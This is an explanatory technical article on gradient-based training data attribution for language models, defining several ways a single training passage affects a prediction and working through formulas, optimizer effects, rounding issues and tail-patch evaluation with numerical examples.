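# Gradient-based attribution: estimating how a single training text changes a language model's predictions

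## What it means for a training passage to affect a prediction

Training data attribution is the study of how the texts in a model's training set affect its predictions. Developers use it to trace errors to their source, choose better training data and look for harmful or copied material. Gradient-based methods estimate how much one passage contributes to a prediction without training a second model. They do this using gradients, which are also used to adjust the model during training.

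### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This log-probability is measured in nats, and its maximum is 0, which corresponds to certainty. A probability of 0.20 is −1.61 nats and 0.25 is −1.39 nats, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is a gain of 0.22 nats.

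The loss is the negative of the log-probability, usually averaged over tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training corpus by changing the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each parameter, and each entry says how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. The training program computes a gradient on a batch, which is a group of passages that it processes together, and an optimizer turns that gradient into an update. In plain gradient descent the update is

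$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Developers more often train language models with AdamW. This optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that parameters with consistently large gradients do not dominate the update. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Because of the running averages, an AdamW update depends on earlier batches as well as the current one. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters from some point in training. To resume an AdamW run exactly, a developer also needs the two running averages from that point.

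Suppose a training passage reads "Carleton College is a liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota, USA", and the target text is "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The passage is invented, but the target is a test prompt from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). We want to know whether the passage raises the log-probability of "USA" given the words before it. This question can be made precise in at least four ways, and the same passage can get a different answer under each.

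### Four effects

Here $z$ is the passage, $q$ is the target text, and $\log p_\theta(q)$ is the target's log-probability under parameters $\theta$. In all four definitions, a positive value means the passage makes the target more probable.

The one-step effect compares a model immediately before and immediately after one update on the passage:

$$\log p_{\theta^{+}}(q) - \log p_{\theta}(q)$$

Here $\theta^{+}$ stands for the parameters after the update. The effect depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the state of the model at the time of the update, so the same passage has different effects at the start and end of training. Chang and colleagues measure a version of this effect with a tail-patch step. They train the finished model for one more step on a single passage, using the original settings, and record the change in the target's probability.

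The removal effect concerns a different history, in which the passage was never in the corpus. Let $A(D,\xi)$ be the parameters that the training algorithm $A$ produces from corpus $D$ with random seed $\xi$. The seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the passages. The removal effect is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\log p_{A(D,\xi)}(q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\log p_{A(D\setminus z,\,\xi)}(q)\big]$$

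where $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over seeds. Statisticians call this leave-one-out influence. The averaging is a choice. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, so that removing a passage shifts the whole distribution, and the average is only one way to describe the shift. In a small regression problem they found a data point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs. A method that tracks only averages would rank that point as unimportant.

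The single-step removal effect stays within one recorded run. Suppose that the passage appeared in the batch at step $s$. Replay the run with the same initial parameters and the same batches, leave the passage out of the batch at step $s$, and carry on to the last step $T$ as before. If the replay ends at parameters $\theta'_T$, the effect is

$$\log p_{\theta_T}(q) - \log p_{\theta'_T}(q)$$

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out and credit the idea to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues. They argue that data order matters because large language models often see each passage only once, so a definition that ignores order is incomplete. If a passage occurs once in a run, and leaving it out changes nothing else about the batches, then its single-step removal effect equals the removal effect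 for one seed, before any averaging. The two differ when training goes over the corpus several times, because the removal effect takes out every appearance of the passage rather than just one.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, define the further-training effect by continuing to train the finished model twice, once on the full training set and once on the same set without the passage, and subtracting one result from the other. Most models stop training before their loss reaches a minimum, so more training would change the target's probability even without the passage, and the subtraction accounts for that change. Wei and colleagues then average over seeds because the order of the data in the extra training is random. They describe the result as the model's sensitivity to the passage rather than the passage's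 contribution to the model. Someone who has only the finished parameters cannot observe that contribution.

| Effect | What it compares | What an exact measurement needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | One model before and after a single update on the passage | Any one checkpoint; the final model is enough |
| Removal | Models trained from the start with and without the passage, averaged over seeds | The training algorithm |
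| Single-step removal | A recorded run and its replay with the passage missing from one batch | The training algorithm and the run's exact batch order |
| Further-training | The final model after more training with and without the passage | The final model |

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and assume at each level that the investigator also has the training data. An investigator with the training algorithm can retrain on any version of the corpus. One who has checkpoints and details such as the learning rates, but cannot rerun the training, can measure one-step effects at several stages and estimate single-step removal effects. One who has only the final model is limited to the one-step effect at the end of training and the further-training effect. Outsiders are commonly in this last position, since they download a model's parameters and cannot repeat its training.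 If the model was trained with AdamW, its published parameters often come without the optimizer's running averages, and an outsider then has to start those averages afresh or use plain gradient descent.

### Where the effects disagree

Suppose the corpus contains ten near-copies of the Carleton College passage. The removal effect of the passage is then close to zero, because the model can still learn where the college is from the copies. The same is true of each copy, but removing all eleven texts might eliminate most of the target's probability. The removal effects of single passages therefore do not add up to the effect of removing the group. The copies influence the one-step effect only through what the model has already learned from them, so at an early checkpoint that has not been trained on any of these texts, the one-step effect can be large for each of the eleven.

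Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this with 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model of 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each copy further on a random half of a set of 1,500 question-and-answer records, then measured how including each record changed the loss on that same record. Including a unique record lowered its loss by 1.41 on average. For records with four near-copies, each differing by one token, the figure was 0.50. That is still well above zero, but each near-copy was in only half of the training sets, so a typical model had been trained on about two of the four. The models nevertheless reproduced the duplicated records far more closely. The overlap between their answers and the originals, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for duplicated records and 0.07 for unique ones. Removing a duplicated record thus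 changed the loss less, even though the models had memorized it more strongly.

Repeated text is not rare in training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus of web text.

A passage can also teach the model something that later training erases. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch for 9,536 steps each. In 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 with a row containing a short inserted text. Two of the inserts were ordinary prose. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of these passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats for the first passage and 0.044 for the second, in all eight seeds. Neither difference was detectable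 at the end of training. This is good evidence of forgetting only for the first passage. The smallest final difference the experiment could reliably detect was 0.025 nats for the first passage and 0.079 for the second, so the second passage's advantage of 0.044 nats could have lasted to the end undetected.

A passage's effect can fade during training even if the passage is repeated many times. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorization, inserted passages that appeared 256 times became steadily more probable until the last insertion and less probable afterwards. Models trained on the insertions early also retained them less well at the end of training than models trained on them late. In such cases, the one-step effect at the time of the update is positive, but the single-step removal effect may be near zero. Both are correct because the first measures what the model learned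 from the update and the second measures how much of that remained at the end of training.

A passage that states a fact the model already knows gives the opposite pattern. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss contains the factor $1-p$, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show by comparing the loss $-\log p$ with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$:

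$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At $p = 0.2$ the factor is 0.8, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01. If the model already expects "USA" in the Carleton College passage, that token contributes almost nothing to the update, although less predictable words elsewhere in the passage may still contribute a lot. A target with a probability of 0.99 also has little room to improve, because its log-probability can rise by only 0.01 nats.

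The one-step effect on the finished model can therefore be near zero in two very different cases. The model may have learned the fact from thousands of other texts, in which case the removal effect is also near zero. Or it may have learned the fact thoroughly from this passage alone, in which case the removal effect is large. Measuring the one-step effect at an earlier checkpoint, where it may still be sizeable, can help tell these cases apart. In the second case, the further-training effect might also be positive, if the model would start to forget the fact when trained further on other texts without this passage.

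The remaining case is a passage that never states the fact. Chang and colleagues prompted a model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. The passage their method ranked highest says that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a sensible guess. Other examples involve no reasoning. When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person.

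*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that after a model learned from one text whose key term was "vermilion", it used that word for the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water. The text made those answers more probable without giving any reason to believe them.

### Influence, support and similarity

To describe these cases, we distinguish influence, support and similarity. A passage influences a target if training on it changes the target's probability, in one of the four senses above. A passage supports a target if a reader who accepted the passage would have good reason to accept the target, most plainly because the passage states it. A passage is similar to a target if they share words, topic or form. Influence depends on the particular model or way of training, while support depends only on what the two texts say. Two texts can be similar without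 either supporting the other. Yu and colleagues make use of this by adding training passages that have the same format as a test question about one invented function but describe a different function.

Whether a passage states a fact is a poor guide to how much training on it changes the model's prediction of that fact. When Chang and colleagues took tail-patch steps on sentences known to state the target fact, the fact's probability rose by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Sentences selected by their gradient-based method raised it by an average of 0.90 points, although many of them did not state the fact. This may be partly because the model had already learned many of the facts, so there was little to gain from training on plain statements of them.

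Similarity is no better a guide to influence. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate the relevance of retrieved passages to a query on a scale from 1 to 5. Passages chosen because their internal model representations were similar to the query's scored 2.83, while those chosen by LoGRA, an existing gradient-based method, scored 2.49. But one training step on the LoGRA passages raised the target's probability almost four times as much as one step on the similar passages. How relevant an attribution method's top passages seem is therefore not a measure of their influence. Someone who wants a source to cite may care more about whether a passage supports the claim, and an ordinary search engine may serve them better.

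### Why removal effects are rarely measured

Measuring a passage's removal effect exactly requires training a model without that passage, and each additional passage requires another model. Chang and colleagues searched a corpus of 365 million passages, and developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat their training even once. Small experiments also take many training runs. Li and colleagues measured the removal effects of just 50 passages on a small GPT-2 model with a training set of 1,024 sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different passage, for a total of 2,550 runs.

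They needed that many seeds because two runs on identical data give different models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance between seeds with the variance from training on different random subsets of the data. The typical ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 3.43 for an image classifier. Those subsets differ in many examples. Removing a single passage changes the data far less but leaves the variation between seeds the same, so the ratio should be much worse.

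Suppose that the target's log-probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and that the passage's true removal effect is 0.005 nats. With $R$ independent runs that include the passage and $R$ that omit it, the standard error of the difference is $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 1,600 runs for a single passage, 800 with it and 800 without.

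One way to remove the variation between seeds is to use the same seed for both training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that no attribution method can predict this variation from the data, since the data are the same. Fixing the seed and every other source of randomness removes it, but changes the question from how a newly trained model would turn out on average to how this specific model would have turned out. The answer for one run may not hold for another. Even a tiny change to the data can greatly change the final parameters. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, altering one row in one batch moved them 44% as far as changing the seed did, with no detectable difference in the loss on unseen text. Even with a fixed seed, each passage still requires a second training run. The one-step effect avoids this, because measuring it takes only a single update and two readings of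 the target's log-probability.

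## The effect of one update on a passage

Measuring a one-step effect requires a checkpoint, a passage, a target text and a learning rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the target text and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the text is a question with an answer, count only the tokens of the answer.
2. Save a copy of the parameters and of the optimizer's running averages, if it has any. Then compute the gradient of the loss on the passage and apply one update.
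3. Score the target again in exactly the same way.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.
5. Restore the saved parameters and running averages.

If the update raises the probability of "USA" in the Carleton College example from 0.200 to 0.204, the one-step effect is 0.020 nats. Without the last step, the next passage would update a model that had already learned from this one, and the results would depend on the order of testing. The first score is the same for every passage, so we compute it only once. One update is enough to test a passage against any number of targets, but each new passage needs its own gradient and update.

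### The first-order formula

A short calculation gives the approximate result of an update without making it. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the passage's loss and $g_q$ the gradient of the target's loss, $-\log p_\theta(q)$, both at the current parameters. The target's loss here is a sum over tokens, to match the score in the first step of the procedure. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$. Over a short distance the target's log-probability changes at a nearly constant rate, so the total change is roughly the gradient of the log-probability, $-g_q$, times the movement:

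$$\log p_{\theta^+}(q) - \log p_\theta(q) \approx (-g_q)\cdot(-\eta\, g_z) = \eta\, g_q\cdot g_z$$

The quantity $g_q\cdot g_z$ is the gradient dot product, which is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two gradients' entries. A small enough update that makes the passage more probable also makes the target more probable if the dot product is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

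The formula treats the target's gradient as constant, although it changes during the step. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, use Taylor's theorem to write the change exactly. With the symbols used here, their result is

$$\log p_{\theta^+}(q) - \log p_\theta(q) = \eta\, g_q\cdot g_z + \eta^2\int_0^1 (1-a)\; g_z^\top\, \nabla^2 \log p_{\theta - a\eta g_z}(q)\; g_z\, da$$

The second term is the second-order remainder. The variable $a$ runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, and $\nabla^2 \log p(q)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which describes how the gradient of that log-probability changes during the step. Halving a small learning rate halves the first term and cuts the remainder to about a quarter, because the remainder contains $\eta^2$.

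Chlon and Huang also derive a condition for the sign of the change. If $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the curvature along the step, the remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2\lVert g_z\rVert^2$ in absolute value, so the target must become more probable whenever $g_q\cdot g_z$ is greater than $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta\lVert g_z\rVert^2$. Nobody knows $\beta$ in advance for a large language model, so researchers have to compare the formula with real updates.

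A model with two parameters shows how the approximation behaves. It represents each text by two numbers, $x$, and gives it the probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns any number into a probability. The parameters start at $\theta = (0,0)$, so every text has a probability of 0.5. The passage is $x = (1,1)$ and the target is $x = (1,0)$. The gradient of the loss for a text is $-(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$, which gives

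$$g_z = (-0.5,\,-0.5), \qquad g_q = (-0.5,\,0), \qquad g_q\cdot g_z = 0.25$$

At a learning rate of 0.2, the formula gives a gain of 0.050 nats. The actual update moves the parameters to (0.1, 0.1) and raises the target's probability to 0.525, a gain of 0.04875 nats. At a learning rate of 2, the formula gives 0.50 nats, while the actual update moves the parameters to (1, 1) and raises the probability to 0.731, a gain of 0.380 nats. The overestimate is 2.5% of the formula's value in the first case and 24% in the second. It occurs because the target's gradient shrinks as the target becomes more probable. By the end of the larger step, the gradient is little more than half its original length.

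### How one step spreads to other texts

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a step into factors that show how training on one text changes predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, restates their decomposition for a single next-token prediction. Suppose that the model trains on token $y$ after the words $x$, and that we want to know what happens to its predictions after other words, $x'$. Before producing probabilities, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The change in the log-probabilities after $x'$ is

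$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') = -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y) + \text{terms of order } \eta^2$$

The product $\mathcal{A}\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$ is easiest to read from right to left. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits after $x$. For the usual training loss, it equals the model's predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the token that came next. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, converts this gradient into a change in the logits after $x'$. It is large when the two predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities, with an adjustment that keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

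Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "USA", "Canada" and "France", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after the passage's words. If the passage continues with "USA", $\mathcal{G}$ is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose also that $\mathcal{K}$ passes on each token's push separately and, together with the learning rate, multiplies it by 0.1. The logits after the target's words then change by +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03. If the probabilities there were 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, the average logit change, weighted by those probabilities, is −0.0115. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts this average, so the log-probabilities change by +0.0915, −0.0385 and −0.0185. "Canada" loses more than "France" because the model gave it a higher probability in the passage.

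If only the network's last layer is trainable, $\mathcal{K}$ has exactly this form, and its multiplier is the inner product of the network's internal representations of the two contexts. This explains why similar texts often influence each other, but earlier layers also contribute when they are trained, and the sign of the effect still depends on which tokens follow each context.

Real passages and targets contain many tokens, and Chlon and Huang write the gradient dot product as a sum over all pairs of them:

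$$g_q\cdot g_z = \sum_{t\in q}\sum_{s\in z} r_t^\top J_t J_s^\top r_s$$

The vector $r$ is the one-hot vector for the actual token minus the predicted probabilities, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The passage's loss is also a sum over tokens, so the total effect is a sum over pairs of one target token and one passage token. A target of 10 tokens and a passage of 100 tokens have 1,000 pairs. The total can be near zero even when some pairs have large effects, because positive and negative effects cancel.

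### Choices that change the result

The size of a one-step effect depends on how the experimenter makes the step. The table gives the change in the target's log-probability, in nats, for several versions of the two-parameter example.

| Version | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | +0.05000 | +0.500 |
| One upward step | +0.04875 | +0.380 |
| One downward step | −0.05125 | −0.620 |
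| Half the difference between the upward and downward results | +0.05000 | +0.500 |
| Two upward steps, each at half the learning rate | +0.04756 | +0.312 |
| One Adam step with empty running averages | +0.09501 | +0.566 |

To check whether a step is small enough for the formula, an experimenter can repeat the measurement at half the learning rate. If the first-order term dominates, the effect should also halve. In the example, reducing the learning rate from 2 to 1 reduces the gain from 0.380 to 0.219 rather than to 0.190, and the difference is due to curvature. An experimenter testing the formula should therefore use a small learning rate. Measuring the effect of a real training step calls for the real learning rate, even though the result then includes the effect of curvature.

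Dividing the target's gain by the passage's own gain removes most of the dependence on step size. For a very small step of plain gradient descent, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{g_q\cdot g_z}{g_z\cdot g_z}$$

Chlon and Huang use this ratio to describe how much of what a model learns from one text transfers to another. In the example it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the target gains half a nat for every nat the passage gains. They mention a fact and its reversal as a pair with orthogonal gradients, which makes the ratio zero. A model could then learn the fact as stated without getting better at predicting the reversal.

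Each repeated step on a passage adds less than the one before, so ten steps have less than ten times the effect of one. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first step in the example gains 0.049 nats and the second adds 0.042, because the passage has become more probable and its gradient has shrunk. For the same reason, two half-size steps gain less than one full-size step in the table.

Averaging an upward and a downward step serves a different purpose. A downward step follows the gradient in the opposite direction and makes the passage less probable. The second-order term has the same sign in both directions, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts the downward result from the upward one and divides by two:

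$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p_{\theta-\eta g_z}(q) - \log p_{\theta+\eta g_z}(q)\right] = \eta\, g_q\cdot g_z + \text{terms of order } \eta^3$$

In the two-parameter model, the higher-order terms also happen to cancel, so the average is exact even at a learning rate of 2. The average estimates the gradient dot product more accurately than a single step does, but it estimates the effect of training on the passage less accurately, because the real update would gain 0.380 nats rather than 0.50.

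Large downward steps also cause problems in language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the probability of one response can concentrate a model's predictions and leave less probability for most alternatives. Ren and Sutherland's decomposition shows that the damage can spread to texts outside the update, and how much it affects them depends partly on the model's current confidence in them. Small steps in both directions are therefore safer than large ones.

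The choice of optimizer can change even the sign of the effect. Without its weight shrinkage, an AdamW update is

$$\theta^+ = \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and the standard algorithm corrects for this. On the first step, the correction makes $\hat m$ equal to the current gradient and $\hat v$ equal to its square. The fraction is then close to +1 or −1 for every parameter, so a parameter with a very small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

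Suppose the passage in the two-parameter model is $x = (3,-1)$ and the target is $x = (1,2)$. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2 moves the parameters to (0.3, −0.1) and raises the target's log-probability by 0.049 nats. A first Adam step moves them to (0.2, −0.2) and lowers it by 0.105 nats. The effects are opposite because Adam changes both parameters by the same amount, even though the passage's second feature is weaker, and the target depends more on the second feature.

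In a real training run, the running averages already include gradients from thousands of earlier batches. With a common setting, the current gradient makes up only 10% of the new average. The parameters would therefore change even if the passage's gradient were zero, so some of the change in the target's score is unrelated to the passage. To isolate the passage's effect, an experimenter can take a second step from the same saved state with the passage's gradient set to zero, then subtract the resulting change in score from the original change. This difference measures only the passage's immediate effect, because its gradient stays in the running averages and continues to change the parameters in later steps.

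The first-order formula needs a matching correction. As Chlon and Huang note, Adam's rescaling belongs between the two gradients, which gives $\eta\, g_q^\top P g_z$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix containing $1/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ for each parameter. If $\hat v$ comes from a long training run, one more passage hardly changes it, and the experimenter can treat $P$ as fixed. If the running averages start empty, $P$ can't be treated as fixed, because $\hat v$ comes entirely from the passage. Someone who downloads a model without its optimizer state might therefore get better results from plain gradient descent, or from first estimating $\hat v$ on a sample of other texts, than from starting Adam with empty averages.

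### Effects smaller than the rounding error

A single passage often changes a prediction so little that rounding can hide the change. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between −2 and −1 are about 0.0078 apart. If a program stores a log-probability of −1.61 in bfloat16, a rise of 0.001 nats will usually disappear.

Rounding can also erase the update itself. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a parameter, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 leaves the parameter unchanged. If this happens to most of the parameters, the experiment will show no effect even though the gradient dot product is clearly positive. Keeping the parameters in 32-bit format prevents this, since the spacing near 0.02 is then about two billionths.

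Rounding is a further problem for long targets. A text of 1,000 tokens might have a total log-probability of −3,000, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.00024 apart, so smaller changes can be lost. It is better to subtract the two scores token by token and add up the differences, or to do the addition in 64-bit format.

Experimenters can measure the remaining error by running the procedure with a learning rate of zero. The result should be zero, and any deviation shows the smallest effect they can trust. Deviations arise because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size or padding changes, so both scores should use the same batch layout. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, must also be off during scoring. A larger learning rate can make the effect larger than the noise, but it also increases the second-order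 remainder. The gradient dot product avoids subtracting two nearly equal scores, but it adds up billions of products with mixed signs, so it also needs a precise number format to limit rounding error in the sum.

### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues use tail-patch steps to evaluate attribution methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. For each target, they take a separate step from the final checkpoint on each of the passages that a method ranks highest. The tail-patch score is the average change in the target's probability:

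$$\text{tail-patch score} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,k}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[p_{\theta^{+}_{q,i}}(q) - p_\theta(q)\right]$$

$Q$ is the set of targets, $k$ is the number of passages per target, and $\theta^{+}_{q,i}$ are the parameters after a step on the passage ranked $i$ for target $q$. The main experiments use 5,415 factual targets and $k = 10$, so each attribution method requires about 54,000 separate updates.

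The score uses probability rather than log-probability, and this changes which effects look large. A rise of 0.52 percentage points increases log-probability by 0.42 nats if the target started at 1%, 0.026 nats if it started at 20%, and 0.006 nats if it started at 90%. For a small update and a target of one token, the change in probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, other things being equal, so it is greatest for targets near 50%. A passage that doubles the probability of a very unlikely answer from 0.01% to 0.02% adds almost nothing to the score.

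The gain of 0.52 percentage points from sentences known to state the target fact is an average over up to ten sentences per fact. The gain was 0.89 points for the top sentence alone, 0.71 averaged over up to three sentences and 0.61 over up to five. The sentences come from T-REx, a dataset that matches facts to Wikipedia text. T-REx has about 2.5 of these sentences per fact on average, so many of the averages must include fewer than ten. These gains are small, given that each update used only a sentence containing the answer.

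The effect of an update depends partly on what the model already knows. Sentences stating a fact raised its probability by 0.32 points on average when the model already predicted the fact correctly, and by 1.10 points when it did not. The same pattern appeared for every attribution method whose passages raised probabilities at all. For example, passages retrieved by BM25, a standard keyword search, raised probabilities by 0.30 points for correct facts and 0.66 for incorrect ones. Attribution methods can therefore be compared on this score only if they are tested on the same target facts.

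The measured effect also depends on how the target is worded. When Chang and colleagues rephrased prompts such as "was born in the city of:" so that the subject no longer came first, as in "The birthplace of … is", the average gain from the same sentences dropped from 0.52 to 0.39 points. In a single step, the model apparently learns something about the particular wording as well as the fact, so testing only one wording can give a wrong estimate of how much it learned from the passage.

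The tail-patch score also does not show how much a passage contributed when the model first trained on it. Chang and colleagues pretrained their model on batches of 1,024 sequences. In plain gradient descent on the average loss, one sequence supplies about a thousandth of each batch's gradient, whereas the passage supplies all of the gradient in a tail-patch step. Their optimizer, Adafactor, rescales gradients, so the ratio between the passage's effects in the two settings is not exactly 1,024.

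Li, Le and colleagues (2025) report larger effects from one update on a batch of sequences in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 232,585 sequences from Wikipedia articles. For each target, they then took one training step on a batch of the 128 highest-ranked sequences. Random sequences raised the target's probability by 0.39%, while those selected by four existing attribution methods raised it by between 4.66% and 7.77%. The random batch serves as a control for the gain from any extra training on the same kind of text. The batch results do not identify which of the 128 sequences caused the gain, and the percentages are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, who trained on one passage at a time.

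### Updating on a passage or placing it in the prompt

A model can also use a passage placed in the prompt before the target, with no change to its parameters. This takes less compute than an update, so it would be a convenient substitute if the two had similar effects. Chlon and Huang compared them directly on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using text from Shakespeare. They measured the loss on each target in bits per token, where one bit is 0.69 nats and a lower loss means a better prediction.

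In the first experiment, the model received 64-token passages, either in its prompt or through one Adam step on each, and then had to predict other passages from the same text. In the second, it had to recall the passage itself. It received eight tokens from a longer passage as a cue and was scored on its predictions of the next 24. The ranges below cover four sets of passages in the first experiment and four single passages in the second.

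| Text to predict | Text supplied | Updates | Cost with the text in the prompt | Cost after the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other passages | 4 passages | One per passage | 6.98–7.23 | 6.59–6.68 |
| Other passages | 256 passages | One per passage | 6.80–7.13 | 5.68–5.70 |
| The same passage | 512 tokens | One pass | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| The same passage | 512 tokens | Four passes | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
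| The same passage | 512 tokens | Sixteen passes | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |

For recalling a passage, putting it in the prompt worked far better than a single pass of training, which for 512 tokens was only one or two updates. The model could copy from its prompt at once, and the updated model did better only after somewhere between four and sixteen passes. For predicting other passages, updating was better from the start. Its average advantage was 0.16 bits per token after a single update on one 64-token passage, and 1.28 after 256 updates.

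The limits of the prompt partly explain the second comparison. GPT-2 accepts only 1,024 tokens, so at most 14 of the 256 passages fitted in the prompt, but four passages fitted easily, so length does not explain that result. Chlon and Huang drew the supplied and tested passages independently, so the supplied passages could help only by showing the general kind of text, and the model made less use of this in its prompt than it could have. The format may have contributed, because they separated the passages with GPT-2's end-of-text marker, and GPT-2 learned in pretraining that the texts before and after this marker are usually unrelated. They also chose the learning rate for the updates by testing three values on separate Shakespeare passages, but did not tune the prompt in a comparable way.

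The two routes differ because the model uses a prompt selectively. In a language model, components called attention heads collect information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight that depends on the token the model is processing. Chlon and Huang write the output of one head as

$$o(u) = \big(1-\alpha(u)\big)\,o_S(u) + \alpha(u)\,o_D(u)$$

where $u$ represents the current token's query to the head, $o_D$ is the information collected from the supplied passage, $o_S$ is the information from the target text so far, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that goes to the passage. The share changes with every token. When the eight-token cue matches a place in the passage, a head can put almost all its attention there and retrieve the next word. Chlon and Huang prove that reading a passage is equivalent, for each head, to a temporary change in weights whose size the model recalculates for every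 query. An update on the passage makes one fixed change before any target is known, and that change then affects every text the model processes.

The effect of putting a passage in the prompt is a poor estimate of the effect of training on it for one step. A passage that contains the exact answer can help a lot in the prompt but only slightly through one update, while an ordinary passage in the same style as the target can help more through an update than in the prompt.

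## Scoring many passages without sequential updates

Testing passages one at a time is slow. With $N$ passages and $M$ target texts, it takes $N$ gradients, $N$ updates and $N \times M$ scorings, plus $M$ scorings of the original model. A million passages and 100 targets require a million updates and 100 million scorings. At one second per passage, the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take more than 11 years. Graphics processors are fast when they run many texts through the same parameters, but here each passage produces its own parameters, so work on different passages cannot share a batch.

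Several methods get around this, and each assumes something about how the effects of different passages combine.

### Independent and sequential effects

Restoring the saved parameters after every passage makes the effects independent. Each is measured from the same model, so many machines can work in parallel. Without that step the effects are sequential, and each passage has to wait for the previous update to finish. Ordinary training combines the two, because the gradients within a batch are computed from the same parameters, but each batch starts from the parameters the previous batch produced.

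The two-parameter model from the previous section shows how far the answers can differ. The passage is $x = (1,1)$, the target is $x = (1,0)$, and both start at a probability of 0.5. The table gives the target's total gain, in nats, from two identical copies of the passage.

| How the two copies are used | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula for each copy, added | 0.1000 | 1.000 |
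| Separate updates from the same start, gains added | 0.0975 | 0.760 |
| One joint update on the sum of both gradients | 0.0950 | 0.566 |
| Two updates in sequence | 0.0905 | 0.439 |

At the larger learning rate, training on either copy alone produces a gain of 0.380 nats. The second copy's gain falls to 0.283 nats when it is counted as half of a joint update, and to 0.059 nats when it follows the first copy in sequence.

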